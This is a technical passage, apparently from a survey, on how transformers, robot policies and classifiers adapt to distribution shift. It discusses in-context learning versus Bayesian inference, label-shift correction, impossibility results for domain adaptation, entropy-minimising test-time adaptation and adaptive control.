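The example describes an ideal learner, and real networks only approximate one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a property that every Bayesian learner has when the order of the data doesn't matter. The learner must give the same probability to an outcome at the next observation as at any later one:

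P(next outcome is z | data) = P(k-th future outcome is z | data)

Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten tosses. A Bayesian learner that began with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. If the learner simulates one more toss before predicting, there is a 2/3 chance of heads, which would raise its prediction to 9/13, and a 1/3 chance of tails, which would lower it to 8/13. The average prediction is still 2/3, because a simulated toss adds no information about the coin.

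Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data for the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average as it conditions on its own samples. The property held for short generated sequences, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. In effect, these models treated their own output as evidence, the same mistake that sequence models make when they learn from their own actions.

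The architecture may be partly responsible. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) notes that these models' output depends on order because of how they encode position and because each item can use only earlier items. The tests used older models and artificial data, so they don't show how far today's models depart from Bayes' rule, but they do show that the Bayesian formula can't exactly describe language models in general. Falck and colleagues give the example of using a model to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial, where the results could differ depending on which patient the model generates first.

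### How transformers perform outside their training range

Departing from Bayes' rule can also be an advantage. A learner that followed the rule exactly could never leave its training range, so a network that does must be using some other procedure.

In 2023 Raventós and colleagues found that the number of distinct training tasks affects whether a transformer can solve new tasks from the same distribution. Goddard and colleagues extended the question to tasks from outside that distribution. They made each task's ten slopes a vector of length one, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained twelve networks, each on tasks from a cap, the region of the sphere within a certain angle of a fixed point. The angles ranged from 15° to 180°, with 180° covering the whole sphere.

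Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks more than 175° from the centre of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

Outside the cap, the networks do better than the Bayes-optimal rule for the same training tasks. The best an ideal Bayesian learner can do there is pick the nearest training task. For a 120° cap and a task at 175°, the nearest training task is 55° away, and picking it gives a mean squared error of about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The networks had a low error on such tasks and behaved much like least squares, which doesn't favor any range of tasks. Goddard and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage to their failure to fit the Bayesian solution.

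A plausible reason is that the cap is so wide that networks gain little by specialising in the tasks inside it. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, and every task outside it is the opposite of one inside, with all ten slopes reversed in sign. Generalising to the remaining 6% is therefore less impressive than the angle suggests. However, networks trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, already showed some ability outside it.

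The networks with narrow caps showed the same trade-off as the two-slope learner. They beat least squares on tasks inside the cap when they had few examples, but the network with the narrowest cap did worse than least squares when it had many examples.

Networks with two, three and ten layers all changed at the same threshold, near 120°, as did networks trained on tasks with fewer dimensions. Similar changes occurred in classification and in some nonlinear tasks, at angles from about 60° to 135°.

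Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048, using 480 networks. With too few training tasks, the networks failed on new tasks, even those from the same cap as the training tasks. With many training tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded only on new tasks from that cap. They succeeded everywhere only when the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread. Training on many similar tasks is therefore poor evidence that a system will adapt to a different one.

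All these tasks were still linear or came from another single known family. Goddard and colleagues report that transformers have failed under other kinds of shift. Yadlowsky and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers largely fail when inputs relate to answers in a kind of way that was absent from training, even if the training was diverse. Hill and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers fail on linear tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

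### When the inputs change

The task can also stay the same while the inputs shift, as when a drone trained on gentle flights has to turn steeply. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, work out what happens in a transformer with a single attention layer. Attention is the operation that lets a transformer combine items from its context. Here the prediction is a weighted average of the y values in the examples:

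prediction = Σ (attention weight of example i) × yᵢ

An example gets a large attention weight if its x matches the x whose y the network must predict, and the network's fixed weights determine what counts as a match. The network learns to recognise matches among its training inputs. If the new inputs are at right angles to all of those, every example gets the same match score and therefore the same attention weight. The network then predicts the average of the examples' y values for every x. With ten distinct inputs, its mean squared error is 90% of the variance of y, and more examples don't reduce it.

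In this case, the context contains the correct answer, because one of the examples has exactly the same input. The network can't use it because its fixed weights don't let it identify that example as the relevant one. Even when the new inputs span the same space as the training inputs, the network can do no better than guessing on some of them. The theorem covers only one layer, but Deng and colleagues report experiments with deeper networks and real data that support the general pattern.

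### When more training tasks make things worse

Adding more training tasks can increase error instead of reducing it. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact error formula for a simplified transformer with linear attention, in the limit of many dimensions. The error is the sum of two terms. One depends only on the overall scale of the test tasks. The other measures misalignment, and it is large when the test tasks vary in directions in which the training tasks varied little.

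Letey and colleagues suggest a simpler measure to build intuition, the average over directions of

(variance of the test tasks) / (variance of the training tasks)

Suppose the training slopes have variances of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in a second. The measure is 1 if the test slopes have the same variances, 0.56 if they vary only in the first direction with a variance of 2, and 5 if they vary only in the second with a variance of 2.

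Letey and colleagues ran simulations with 120 directions, in which the variance of the training slopes fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. Adding distinct training tasks steadily reduced the error when the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, but could increase it when the two were poorly aligned.

A likely explanation is that a network with few training tasks has only a rough estimate of which directions matter, and more tasks make it more precise. The added precision helps if the estimate is correct in deployment, but otherwise it leads the network to discount real signals. Letey and colleagues also show that training on exactly the tasks expected in deployment isn't always best. They report that their alignment measure predicts the errors of ordinary transformers too.

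An ideal Bayesian learner shows how much harm such a discount does. Suppose its training slopes were normally distributed around zero with variance v, x is always 1, and the noise has variance 1. After n observations, its average estimate is the true slope multiplied by

v / (v + 1/n)

If v is 0.2 and the true slope is 3, the average estimate is 2.0 after ten observations and 2.99 after a thousand. Unlike the learner that trained on two slopes, this learner eventually approaches the true slope. Adaptation is therefore slow when a task was rare in training, and a learner that follows Bayes' rule may be unable to adapt to a task that was missing.

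### Choosing between kinds of rule

The tasks so far required finding the right values within one kind of rule. Networks can also use context to choose between kinds of rule, which is relevant to the harder problem of a wrong structure. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a network sees examples of a rule that pairs each of 16 symbols with another. In half the training sequences, the rule is a rotation, which moves every symbol the same number of places around a circle, and in the rest it is an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. There are only 16 rotations but about 20 trillion pairings.

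After one example, an ideal Bayesian learner can't tell whether the rule is a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount, or an arbitrary pairing of symbols. If a second example shows the same shift, the probability of a rotation rises to 94%, because an arbitrary pairing would repeat the shift only one time in 15. After a third, it is 99.5%. A transformer with 2.8 million weights closely matched the ideal learner. Its uncertainty about the next answer differed from the learner's by 0.12 bits on average, where complete uncertainty about 16 symbols is 4 bits. When a later example contradicted the rotation, the network dropped that rule in a single step.

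The network did much worse when Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and put a key to the new labels at the start. The average difference rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million weights did hardly better, at 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-weight network for longer didn't help.

In further tests, a network trained only to read the key did so perfectly, but one trained to read the key and then apply a known shift was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the relabelling stayed the same in all sequences, the average difference fell to 0.009 bits. The context contained everything needed for the right answer, and a network could learn each part of the procedure separately. But training failed to combine the parts, so the weights didn't contain the full procedure, and more data in the context can't supply it.

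Relabelling did no harm when the rules required no arithmetic. In one such kind of rule, the symbols form pairs, and each symbol leads to its partner. On these rules, the network differed from the ideal learner by an average of 0.009 bits, even with new labels every time. It could also distinguish them from rules that run in cycles of three, estimating the probability of each kind to within 0.001 on average.

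In all these tests, training included every kind of rule that the network later had to recognise. Suppose a network trained only on pairs and cycles of three is given a cycle of four, in which A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. After the first two steps, an ideal Bayesian learner with the same training would rule out pairs and predict with certainty that C leads back to A. Neither kind of rule allows the actual next step, from C to D, so Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer.

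Commercial language models have trained on a far wider range of rules. When Dalal and colleagues gave them the same tasks, the models' confidence moved in the right direction, but its error was about 55 times that of the small network built for the purpose. They consider this figure rough because they could see only part of the models' output probabilities. How a transformer picks the right rule from its context is still an open question, according to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026).

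Designers can deliberately train a network on a wide range of tasks. Rezaee describes TabPFN, a network for tabular data that gets most of its assumptions from training on many synthetic tasks. With small changes to how the data are presented, the same network can also forecast time series. Its designers chose a distribution of tasks instead of a single equation, and that distribution can be wrong too.

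### Robots trained in randomised simulators

Roboticists use the same idea. A robot can practise for much longer in a simulator than in the real world, but no simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulator's physical settings from run to run. This is called domain randomisation. A policy trained this way can learn one cautious way of moving that works across all the settings, or it can infer the current settings and adjust.

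Yu and colleagues took the second approach in 2017. They trained one network to estimate physical quantities from recent motion and another to act on the estimates. Kumar and colleagues followed in 2021 with rapid motor adaptation for legged robots, which infers a short list of numbers instead of named quantities. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, use a similar design to train a two-legged robot:

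1. The simulator draws new physical settings, such as extra body mass and the properties of the feet.
2. A "teacher" policy receives these settings, along with other quantities that the real robot can't measure. An encoder compresses them into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to walk with its help.
3. A "student" encoder receives only the recent readings of the robot's own sensors, and it learns to produce the same list of numbers.
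4. The real robot uses the student encoder, because the simulator's settings are no longer available.

The student only has to recover what the teacher's encoder kept in the list, which is whatever helped the robot walk. The list doesn't measure mass or friction, so two different conditions that call for the same movements can get the same list. The method is therefore meant to produce good decisions rather than an accurate description of the conditions.

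A short history may also contain less information than its length suggests, because a robot's state changes little from one reading to the next. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculate this effect for linear regression. When the input in question is independent of the context, ℓ correlated examples are worth only

ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and k measures the correlation, starting at 1 when there is none. If the correlation between readings decays over about ten steps, k is about 10. With little noise, 500 readings are then worth about 50.

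Prediction becomes easier if the input in question is correlated with recent ones. Similarly, the one-step predictions in Ljung's experiment looked excellent although the model was poor. The formula doesn't cover walking robots, but it suggests that good predictions of the next moment are weak evidence that an encoder has inferred the physics. The robot also needs excitation. For instance, it learns little about how slippery a flat floor is by standing still on it.

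### Conditions the simulator did not include

A real condition can lie outside the randomised range because a value is too extreme. Suppose a drone's simulator varied its mass between 1.0 and 1.2 kg, and the loaded drone weighs 1.35 kg. An ideal Bayesian learner would settle on 1.2 kg, the nearest mass in that range. It would predict that the drone hovers at 11.8 newtons of thrust, but the drone would actually accelerate downwards at about 1.1 m/s². A real network might extrapolate beyond 1.2 kg, as the transformers trained on wide caps did, but its designers can find out only by testing it.

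A condition can also involve physics that the simulator lacks. If the simulator had only rigid loads and the real load swings on a cable, no mass setting describes the load's motion. An encoder that works from recent history could estimate a mass that rises and falls with the swing. This might be good enough for gentle flight, because the encoder keeps revising its estimate, but it would not predict where the load will pull next.

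Dai and colleagues write that a fixed training range can't fully cover conditions such as heavy payloads and severe hardware damage. They say a policy may fail outright in those conditions, but training it on a range wide enough to include everything can make it too cautious. They also argue that history encoders struggle to recover the physics under severe disturbances. That argument isn't independent evidence, because it supports their own rival method.

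Dai and colleagues' robot walked with a payload of 80% of its own weight and on an oiled floor, and they describe its performance as competitive with conventional methods. But they changed the weights to achieve this. The team collected real data under the new conditions, used the data to retrain a learned model of the robot's motion, and then retrained the policy inside that model. The result shows that a robot can adapt to such conditions, but not that it can do so by inference from recent history alone.

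Other recent systems also avoid relying on a fixed network outside its training range. *RoVerFly* included cable-suspended loads in the training range from the start. Altawaitan and Atanasov's drone updated its flight model during use.

### What training coverage decides

A network that adapts through context avoids some of the limits of a single equation with adjustable numbers. It can switch between kinds of rule within a few examples, without test signals or updates that might make its weights drift. If its training tasks were varied enough, it can also solve tasks outside the training range that the Bayes-optimal rule would get wrong.

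For a fixed-weight network, training coverage sets the limits of the model class. An engineer can tell from a textbook equation which behaviours it excludes. A network's class depends on which tasks its training contained, how they were distributed, how the inputs were presented and which procedures the optimisation found. It can't be inferred from the number of weights or from success on tasks similar to the training tasks. Someone judging a fixed-weight system therefore needs to know what its designers varied in training, and should test it by varying conditions they held constant.

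Flexible training also can't extract information that the data don't contain. In the earlier example of a controller with a fixed gain of 1, three different systems produced statistically identical records. Suppose 90% of a network's training simulators simulated the system with a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the rest simulated the other two. An ideal learner would give that system a probability of 90% whether it had seen ten steps or a million. Its confidence would come entirely from the training mix, and the operator couldn't tell this from the output.

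## Changing weights without labels

Updating a network's weights during deployment can lead to predictions that the original weights could not produce with any context. But the updates need a signal, and in many deployments nobody supplies the right answers. A hospital's classifier, for example, may process thousands of X-rays before doctors confirm the diagnoses. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using unlabelled inputs like these.

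### Recovering changed proportions

Suppose a classifier flags patients who may have a disease. In trials it flagged 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. In a new hospital it flags 34% of all patients. If p is the share of patients who are sick, then

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34

and p is 20%. The hospital can work this out without diagnosing anyone.

The calculation assumes that the classifier still catches 90% of the sick. If a new variant of the disease is harder to see and the classifier catches only 60%, the same 34% implies that 35% of patients are sick.

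| | Classifier catches 90% of the sick | Classifier catches 60% of the sick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients flagged | 34% | 34% |
| Share of patients who are sick | 20% | 35% |
| Sick patients among those flagged | 53% | 62% |
| Sick patients among those not flagged | 3% | 21% |

These two hospitals can't be distinguished by their flag rates, however many patients pass through, but a few labels would be enough. A doctor who examined 50 unflagged patients at each hospital would expect to find one or two sick people in the first and ten or eleven in the second.

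More detailed output can show that something other than the share of sick patients has changed, but it can't rule this out. Suppose the classifier gives a high, medium or low score, and flags the first two. In trials, 60% of the sick scored high and 30% medium, while 5% of the healthy scored high and 15% medium. If 20% of patients are sick, 16% of all patients should score high and 18% medium. If the hospital instead sees 10% high and 24% medium, no share of sick patients fits those figures, so something else has changed. But the hospital could also see 16% high and 18% medium if 35% of patients were sick with the new variant, and 36% of them scored high and 24% medium.

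Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the calculation to any number of classes. Label shift is their term for a change in the proportions of the classes when each class still produces the same kinds of input. The correction has four steps:

1. On labelled data from before deployment, measure how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. These rates form the confusion matrix.
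2. In deployment, count how often the classifier gives each answer.
3. Find the class proportions that, multiplied by the confusion matrix, produce those counts.
4. Divide each new proportion by the old one, and retrain the classifier with its training examples weighted by these ratios.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true proportions if label shift is the only change, every class met in deployment occurred in training, and the confusion matrix is invertible. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also gives invertibility as the condition for identifying the proportions this way. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier flags the sick and the healthy at different rates, so even a poor classifier can meet this condition.

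A poor classifier needs more data. The standard error of the estimated share is the standard error of the flag rate divided by the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags sick and healthy patients. With 1,000 patients, that is about 2 percentage points for the classifier above, but 13 points for one that flags 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy.

The correction can change decisions substantially. If 5% of patients were sick in training and 20% are now, a patient with a predicted 30% chance of disease actually has a 67% chance, assuming the classifier was well calibrated in training.

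Lipton and colleagues also use the answer rates to detect shift, because under label shift the proportions have changed if and only if those rates have. This test depends on the same assumption, so it would detect nothing if the hospital moved from the first column of the table to the second.

The same inputs can lead to a different conclusion under a different assumption. Covariate shift assumes that the inputs change but the chance of each label given the input does not. Lipton and colleagues use coughing as an example. Suppose that 1% of patients normally have pneumonia, and that 90% of those patients and 10% of the others cough. One winter, the share of patients who cough rises from 10.8% to 18%. The share with pneumonia would then be 10% under label shift but only 1.6% under covariate shift. Choosing between the two assumptions requires medical knowledge, which here favours label shift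 because pneumonia causes coughing.

### What no algorithm can do without labels

Much of the work on adapting to new inputs assumes covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this assumption guarantees little. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from deployment, as many of each as it likes. It has to do nearly as well in deployment as the best classifier in a given class. They examine three assumptions:

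- Covariate shift holds.
- The inputs are similar, in the sense that training and deployment give nearly the same probability to any region where two classifiers in the class disagree.
- Some single classifier in the class has a low error in both training and deployment.

The last two together are enough, and the learner then doesn't need to adapt at all. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound behind this:

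deployment error ≤ training error + A + λ

where A is the largest difference in probability over those regions, and λ is the smallest total that one classifier's two errors can have. Covariate shift combined with only one of the other assumptions is not enough. For any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a case that satisfies the pair and in which, with probability at least one half, the algorithm gets at least half of the deployment inputs wrong.

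The proof uses two worlds that give the algorithm the same data. In both, the inputs are closely spaced points along a line. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and deployment uses only the even-numbered points. Any interval contains about as many odd points as even ones, so the training and deployment inputs are similar. The even points are labelled 0 in one world and 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because training included no even points. A prediction that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the algorithm's two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them must be 50% or more.

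The example is relevant to real systems, even though real labels rarely alternate from one point to the next. A system with complex inputs almost never sees exactly the same input twice, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that nearly any labels in deployment are then consistent with covariate shift. To rule out the bad cases, a designer has to assume something about how the labels of similar inputs are related.

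Ben-David describes one such assumption, that boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few inputs. If training inputs are also not too sparse where deployment inputs are dense, a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example has a guaranteed bound on its error. The bound is weak when inputs have many features. With ten features, halving the part of the bound that depends on the number of training examples takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

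Without that kind of smoothness, a learner can need an unrealistic number of examples. Ben-David cites a lower bound from joint work with Urner that applies even if the learner knows a very simple class containing a perfect classifier for deployment. A grid of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 possible images, and by this bound, guaranteeing at most 10% error nine times out of ten can require almost 900 trillion examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner add that most of a sample that large can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data are provably useful, though not sufficient in realistic amounts.

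Unlabelled data shows which inputs a system now receives. This matters when no model the system can choose is right everywhere, as with straight lines fitted to a curve, because the best choice then depends on where the inputs fall. The system can adapt by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs.

Ben-David and colleagues show how this reweighting can reduce or increase error. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each available classifier answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. In training, the label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best threshold is 0.7, which errs on 10% of the training inputs. In deployment, all inputs lie above 0.9. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the system answers 1 to all of them. This reduces the error from 100% to 0 if the labels above 0.9 are still 1, but increases it from 0 to 100% if they have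 changed to 0, and the system receives the same data in both cases.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Methods for neural networks rely on the same kind of assumptions, though these are often unstated. The simplest method changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts each internal feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies an adjustable scale and shift. In batch normalisation, the mean and standard deviation come from batches of training data, and the deployed network uses stored averages of them. To adapt, the system replaces these averages with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If fog raises a feature by the same amount in every photograph, subtracting the new mean removes the effect completely.

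In Corrales and Ríos Insua's experiment, new normalisation statistics produced most of the gain in accuracy. They used CIFAR10-C, a benchmark of small photographs with 15 artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. The unadapted network classified 56% of the images correctly on average, and new normalisation statistics raised this to 79%. Tent, a well-known method that also trains the scales and shifts, reached 80%.

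The method assumes that a change in a feature's mean comes from a change in conditions, not in the mix of classes. Suppose a feature is close to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the network decides at zero. In a batch that is half cats, the mean is 0 and nothing changes. In a batch of 90% cats, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation moves the cats from +1 to +0.33. In a batch of only cats, the mean is about +1, and the network classifies roughly half of them as dogs. A security camera that sees the same few objects for hours would produce batches like this.

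Matching the statistics also can't detect a change in what the features mean. If a new scanner swapped light and dark, cats might sit at −1 and dogs at +1. The mean and spread would be unchanged, but every answer would be wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing more generally that a network can have low training error and features that look alike in training and deployment, yet still fail in deployment.

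### Minimising entropy

Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, works as follows:

1. The network computes class probabilities for a batch of unlabelled inputs, using the batch's own normalisation statistics.
2. The system computes the average entropy of these predictions, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the network is certain and highest when all classes look equally likely.
3. It changes the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers by a small step that lowers the entropy.
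4. It continues from the new values with the next batch.

According to Corrales and Ríos Insua, the vast majority of test-time adaptation methods minimise entropy. They explain that this assumes the classes form separate clusters with few inputs between them. A boundary produces fewer uncertain predictions when it runs through a gap between clusters than when it runs through a cluster, so lowering the entropy moves the boundary into a gap. This helps only if it is the right gap, so the method depends on starting from a trained network whose boundary is already nearly correct.

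The mathematics of the two-class case shows the risk. Let z be the log-odds that the network gives to class 1, and π the corresponding probability. The entropy changes with z at the rate

−z π(1 − π)

so lowering the entropy always pushes z further from zero, towards the side it is already on. The true label doesn't appear in the formula. The push is strongest for predictions made with about 82% confidence, and it is almost five times weaker at 99%. A moderately confident mistake therefore gets as strong a push as a moderately confident right answer.

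Tent can still correct mistakes because all inputs share the same scales and shifts. If fog has moved a few cat images across the boundary but most are still on the right side, the updates from the majority can move the others back. If most have crossed, the updates move the rest across too.

The objective also has a useless solution, because a network that classifies every input as a cat with complete certainty has zero entropy. If a stream contains many cats in a row, each step can make "cat" a little more likely for every input, until the network classifies nearly everything as a cat, a failure called collapse. Corrales and Ríos Insua attribute such instability to losses that depend on the model's own output, since each update also changes the target of the next one.

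### Learning from an auxiliary task

Some methods avoid this circularity by giving the network a task for which the system can generate the correct answers. In 2020 Sun and colleagues trained networks with shared early layers on two tasks at once, recognising the object in a picture and identifying how many quarter turns the picture had been rotated. In deployment, the system rotates each incoming picture, updates the shared layers until the network recognises the rotation, and then classifies the object.

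The rotation labels are always correct, so the network can't lower this loss by becoming confident in its own mistakes. The method assumes that whatever helps the network recognise rotation also helps it recognise objects. This is plausible for pictures of cars, which have a clear top and bottom, but a photograph of a ball looks much the same after a quarter turn. An update can also improve performance on the rotation task by using features that the main task doesn't need, or by degrading features that it does need. Designers also have to include the auxiliary task before deployment, whereas Tent can start from any trained network with suitable normalisation layers.

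Another problem is deciding how much to adapt. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) notes that the results depend strongly on which weights the system updates and for how many steps, and that extra steps can make them worse. Engineers need labels to see when accuracy begins to fall and stop there, but without labels they can see only the loss, which may still be improving.

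### Averaging and resetting the weights

Other methods limit the damage the updates can do. CoTTA, from 2022, keeps a slowly moving average of the network's weights and uses the averaged network's predictions as targets, so that one bad batch has little effect. It also restores a few randomly chosen weights to their trained values at each step. EATA, from the same year, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in training. A system can also return to the trained weights at regular intervals.

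All of these assume that the trained network is still reasonable to return to. Like leakage in adaptive control, a reset removes useful learning along with the accumulated errors, so a system facing a permanent change has to relearn it after every reset.

Two studies from 2023 showed how much these methods needed such protection. Zhao and colleagues compared ten methods under the same conditions and found that settings such as the step size are very hard to choose without labels, because each batch affects how the system handles later ones. The results also depended heavily on the network being adapted, and no method could handle every common kind of shift. Press and colleagues tested methods on a very long stream of images whose corruptions changed gradually. All but one of the established methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than the unadapted network.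 Resetting the network to its trained state at regular intervals did at least as well as the best of them.

### Keeping several hypotheses

Collapse is still a problem in 2026. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, argue that different solutions can have similarly low entropy. They ran DeYO, a method that minimises entropy on selected inputs, five times on the same blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have meant choosing the one with the second-lowest accuracy.

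Their proposal is to keep several adapted versions of the network at once:

1. Make several copies of the normalisation parameters, and let the copies share all the other weights.
2. Update each copy to lower its own entropy, with different optimiser settings.
3. Add a term to the loss that rewards the copies for differing from each other.
4. Average the copies' predictions.

Shamsi and colleagues try several versions of the third step. One rewards different predictions, another pushes the parameters apart, and a third makes the copies respond differently to small changes in the image.

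The test uses ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to photographs from 1,000 classes. The table gives the accuracy at the highest severity when the mix of classes changes during the stream. The network is a ResNet-50 that normalises each image separately, so its statistics don't depend on the batch. SAR is another refinement of entropy minimisation.

| Method | Average over 15 corruptions | Zoom blur | Fog |
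| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 24.9% | 33.6% |
| Tent | 21.2% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 29.8% | 35.3% |
| DeYO | 41.7% | 14.6% | 1.0% |
| Several copies, no diversity term | 41.7% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Several copies that respond differently to image changes | 43.3% | 17.5% | 15.8% |

Tent made the network worse on ten of the 15 corruptions. DeYO raised the average by 11 points over no adaptation, but the network lost almost all of its performance in fog. Keeping diverse copies gave the best average and prevented part of that loss, though performance in fog was still less than half that of the unadapted network. SAR had a lower average than DeYO but lost at most about four points on any corruption, so it would be the better choice for a system that has to work in every kind of weather.

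The results depend on the network as much as on the method. Tent raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 53.1% on a vision transformer, with the same images and changing mix of classes.

The gains from several copies were larger when images arrived one at a time. The best version raised the ResNet's average from DeYO's 44.4% to 46.9%, and the transformer's from 60.6% to 63.4%. On zoom blur, where DeYO's results had varied widely between runs, the transformer improved from 38.4% to 54.8%. Much of that improvement made up for a weakness of DeYO, since Tent alone reached 49.1% there.

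Averaging helps when the copies produce different errors. It can't help much when lowering entropy itself makes predictions worse, because every copy then shares the error, as the results in fog suggest. Each additional copy also requires another pass through the network.

These benchmarks also test only one kind of wrong assumption, because the inputs change but the meaning of the labels does not. A foggy photograph of a cat, for example, is still a photograph of a cat. High accuracy on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a method can adapt to a disease whose appearance has changed.

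### Keeping a probability distribution

Corrales and Ríos Insua go further and propose keeping a whole probability distribution over the adjustable parameters. For each new batch, the system does three things:

1. It widens the distribution, because conditions may have changed, and can also pull its centre back towards the trained values.
2. It multiplies the weight of each parameter setting by exp(−β × loss), where the loss is usually the entropy of the predictions and β sets how much the new data count.
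3. It averages the predictions over the new distribution.

The pull in the first step gradually resets the weights. If each step removes 1% of the distance to the trained values, an adaptation that the new data doesn't support loses half its size in about 69 steps.

The second step has the form of Bayes' rule, with the loss in place of a likelihood. This factor measures how confident a parameter setting makes the network, rather than how well the setting predicts what happened, so the distribution can become narrow around settings that are confident and wrong. The constant β corresponds to the power η in SafeBayes, but the system can't choose β in the same way because it never observes the labels, so designers have to set it some other way. Corrales and Ríos Insua say the same of the speed at which the parameters drift, which unlabelled data alone can't identify.

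Their experiments give limited support for keeping a distribution. On CIFAR10-C, their method classified 82% of the images correctly, compared with 80% for Tent. But the version they tested there reduces the distribution to a single point, ignores the curvature information from earlier steps, and uses a different loss from Tent's. The two-point gain may come from the loss or from better-sized steps, so it doesn't show that tracking uncertainty helps. They do keep a full distribution in some small examples with two-dimensional data. In those examples, the decision boundary followed the classes as they drifted, and in one of them the uncertainty stayed high far from the data.

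Gradual drift is a favourable case for such a method. Suppose one class is clustered around −1 and the other around +1, with the boundary at 0, and both clusters move slowly to the right until they are at +1 and +3. A system that updates throughout can keep its boundary between the clusters, ending near 2. A system that is off during the move restarts with its boundary at 0, to the left of both clusters. It assigns every input to the second class, and lowering the entropy only makes it more certain. Both systems now receive the same inputs, but the second cannot learn from them which cluster belongs to which class.

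## Changing weights with feedback, and enlarging the model

With one labelled example from each cluster, the second system could have matched each cluster to its class. Many deployed systems get feedback this informative. A drone's sensors measure its motion a moment after its model predicts it, and a program that forecasts electricity demand receives the actual figure the next day. Such a system can measure its errors directly, so how far it can correct them depends largely on which weights it is allowed to change.

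### Fixed features and adjustable weights

A common design keeps most of a trained network fixed and adapts only its last few weights. The fixed part turns raw inputs into features, quantities that proved useful in training, and the adjustable weights combine them into a prediction. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, work out what this costs when the features are slightly wrong. Their system follows

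next x = Ax + Bu + noise

where x is a list of measurements, u is the control, and A and B are unknown tables of numbers. For a cart that balances a pole, x has four entries and u has one, so A and B contain 20 numbers. Instead of learning all 20, the controller assumes that A and B are a weighted sum of a few fixed tables, which play the part of the features. Pre-training on related systems supplies these tables, and only their weights adapt. The feature error δ is 0 if the fixed tables can produce the same systems as the correct ones. It is the sine of an angle, so an error of 0.2 means that the two sets are about 12° apart.

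The controller works as follows:

1. It starts with a controller that keeps the system stable but may perform poorly.
2. It runs the current controller for a while, with random test signals added if the data would otherwise have too little excitation.
3. It fits the weights to the new data by least squares.
4. It computes the controller that would be best if the fitted model were exactly right, and runs that one for twice as long.
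5. If the measurements or the gains exceed preset limits, it returns to the first controller for good.

The regret is the total extra cost after T steps, compared with a controller that knows A and B. With test signals, its expected value is at most

c₀ log² T + c₁ √(mk) √T log T + c₂ √δ T

where m is the number of adjustable weights, k is the number of controls, and the c's don't depend on T. If ordinary operation already provides enough excitation, the system needs no test signals, and the limit improves to

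c₁ log² T + c₂ δ² T

with different constants. The early terms are the cost of estimating the weights. They grow more slowly than T, so their share per step fades to nothing. The last term adds the same amount at every step, because the weights settle on a best-in-class fit that is not the true system, and the controller computed from it stays slightly wrong.

Lee and colleagues call this last term unavoidable unless the features adapt too. That is true in general, though a wrong model can occasionally give the best controller, as with the self-tuning regulator. Part of the term in the first formula comes from the test signals, which disturb the system for as long as it runs because the algorithm keeps their variance above a floor proportional to √δ. The floor makes a large difference when the features are good. At δ = 0.01, for example, √δ is 0.1 and δ² is 0.0001.

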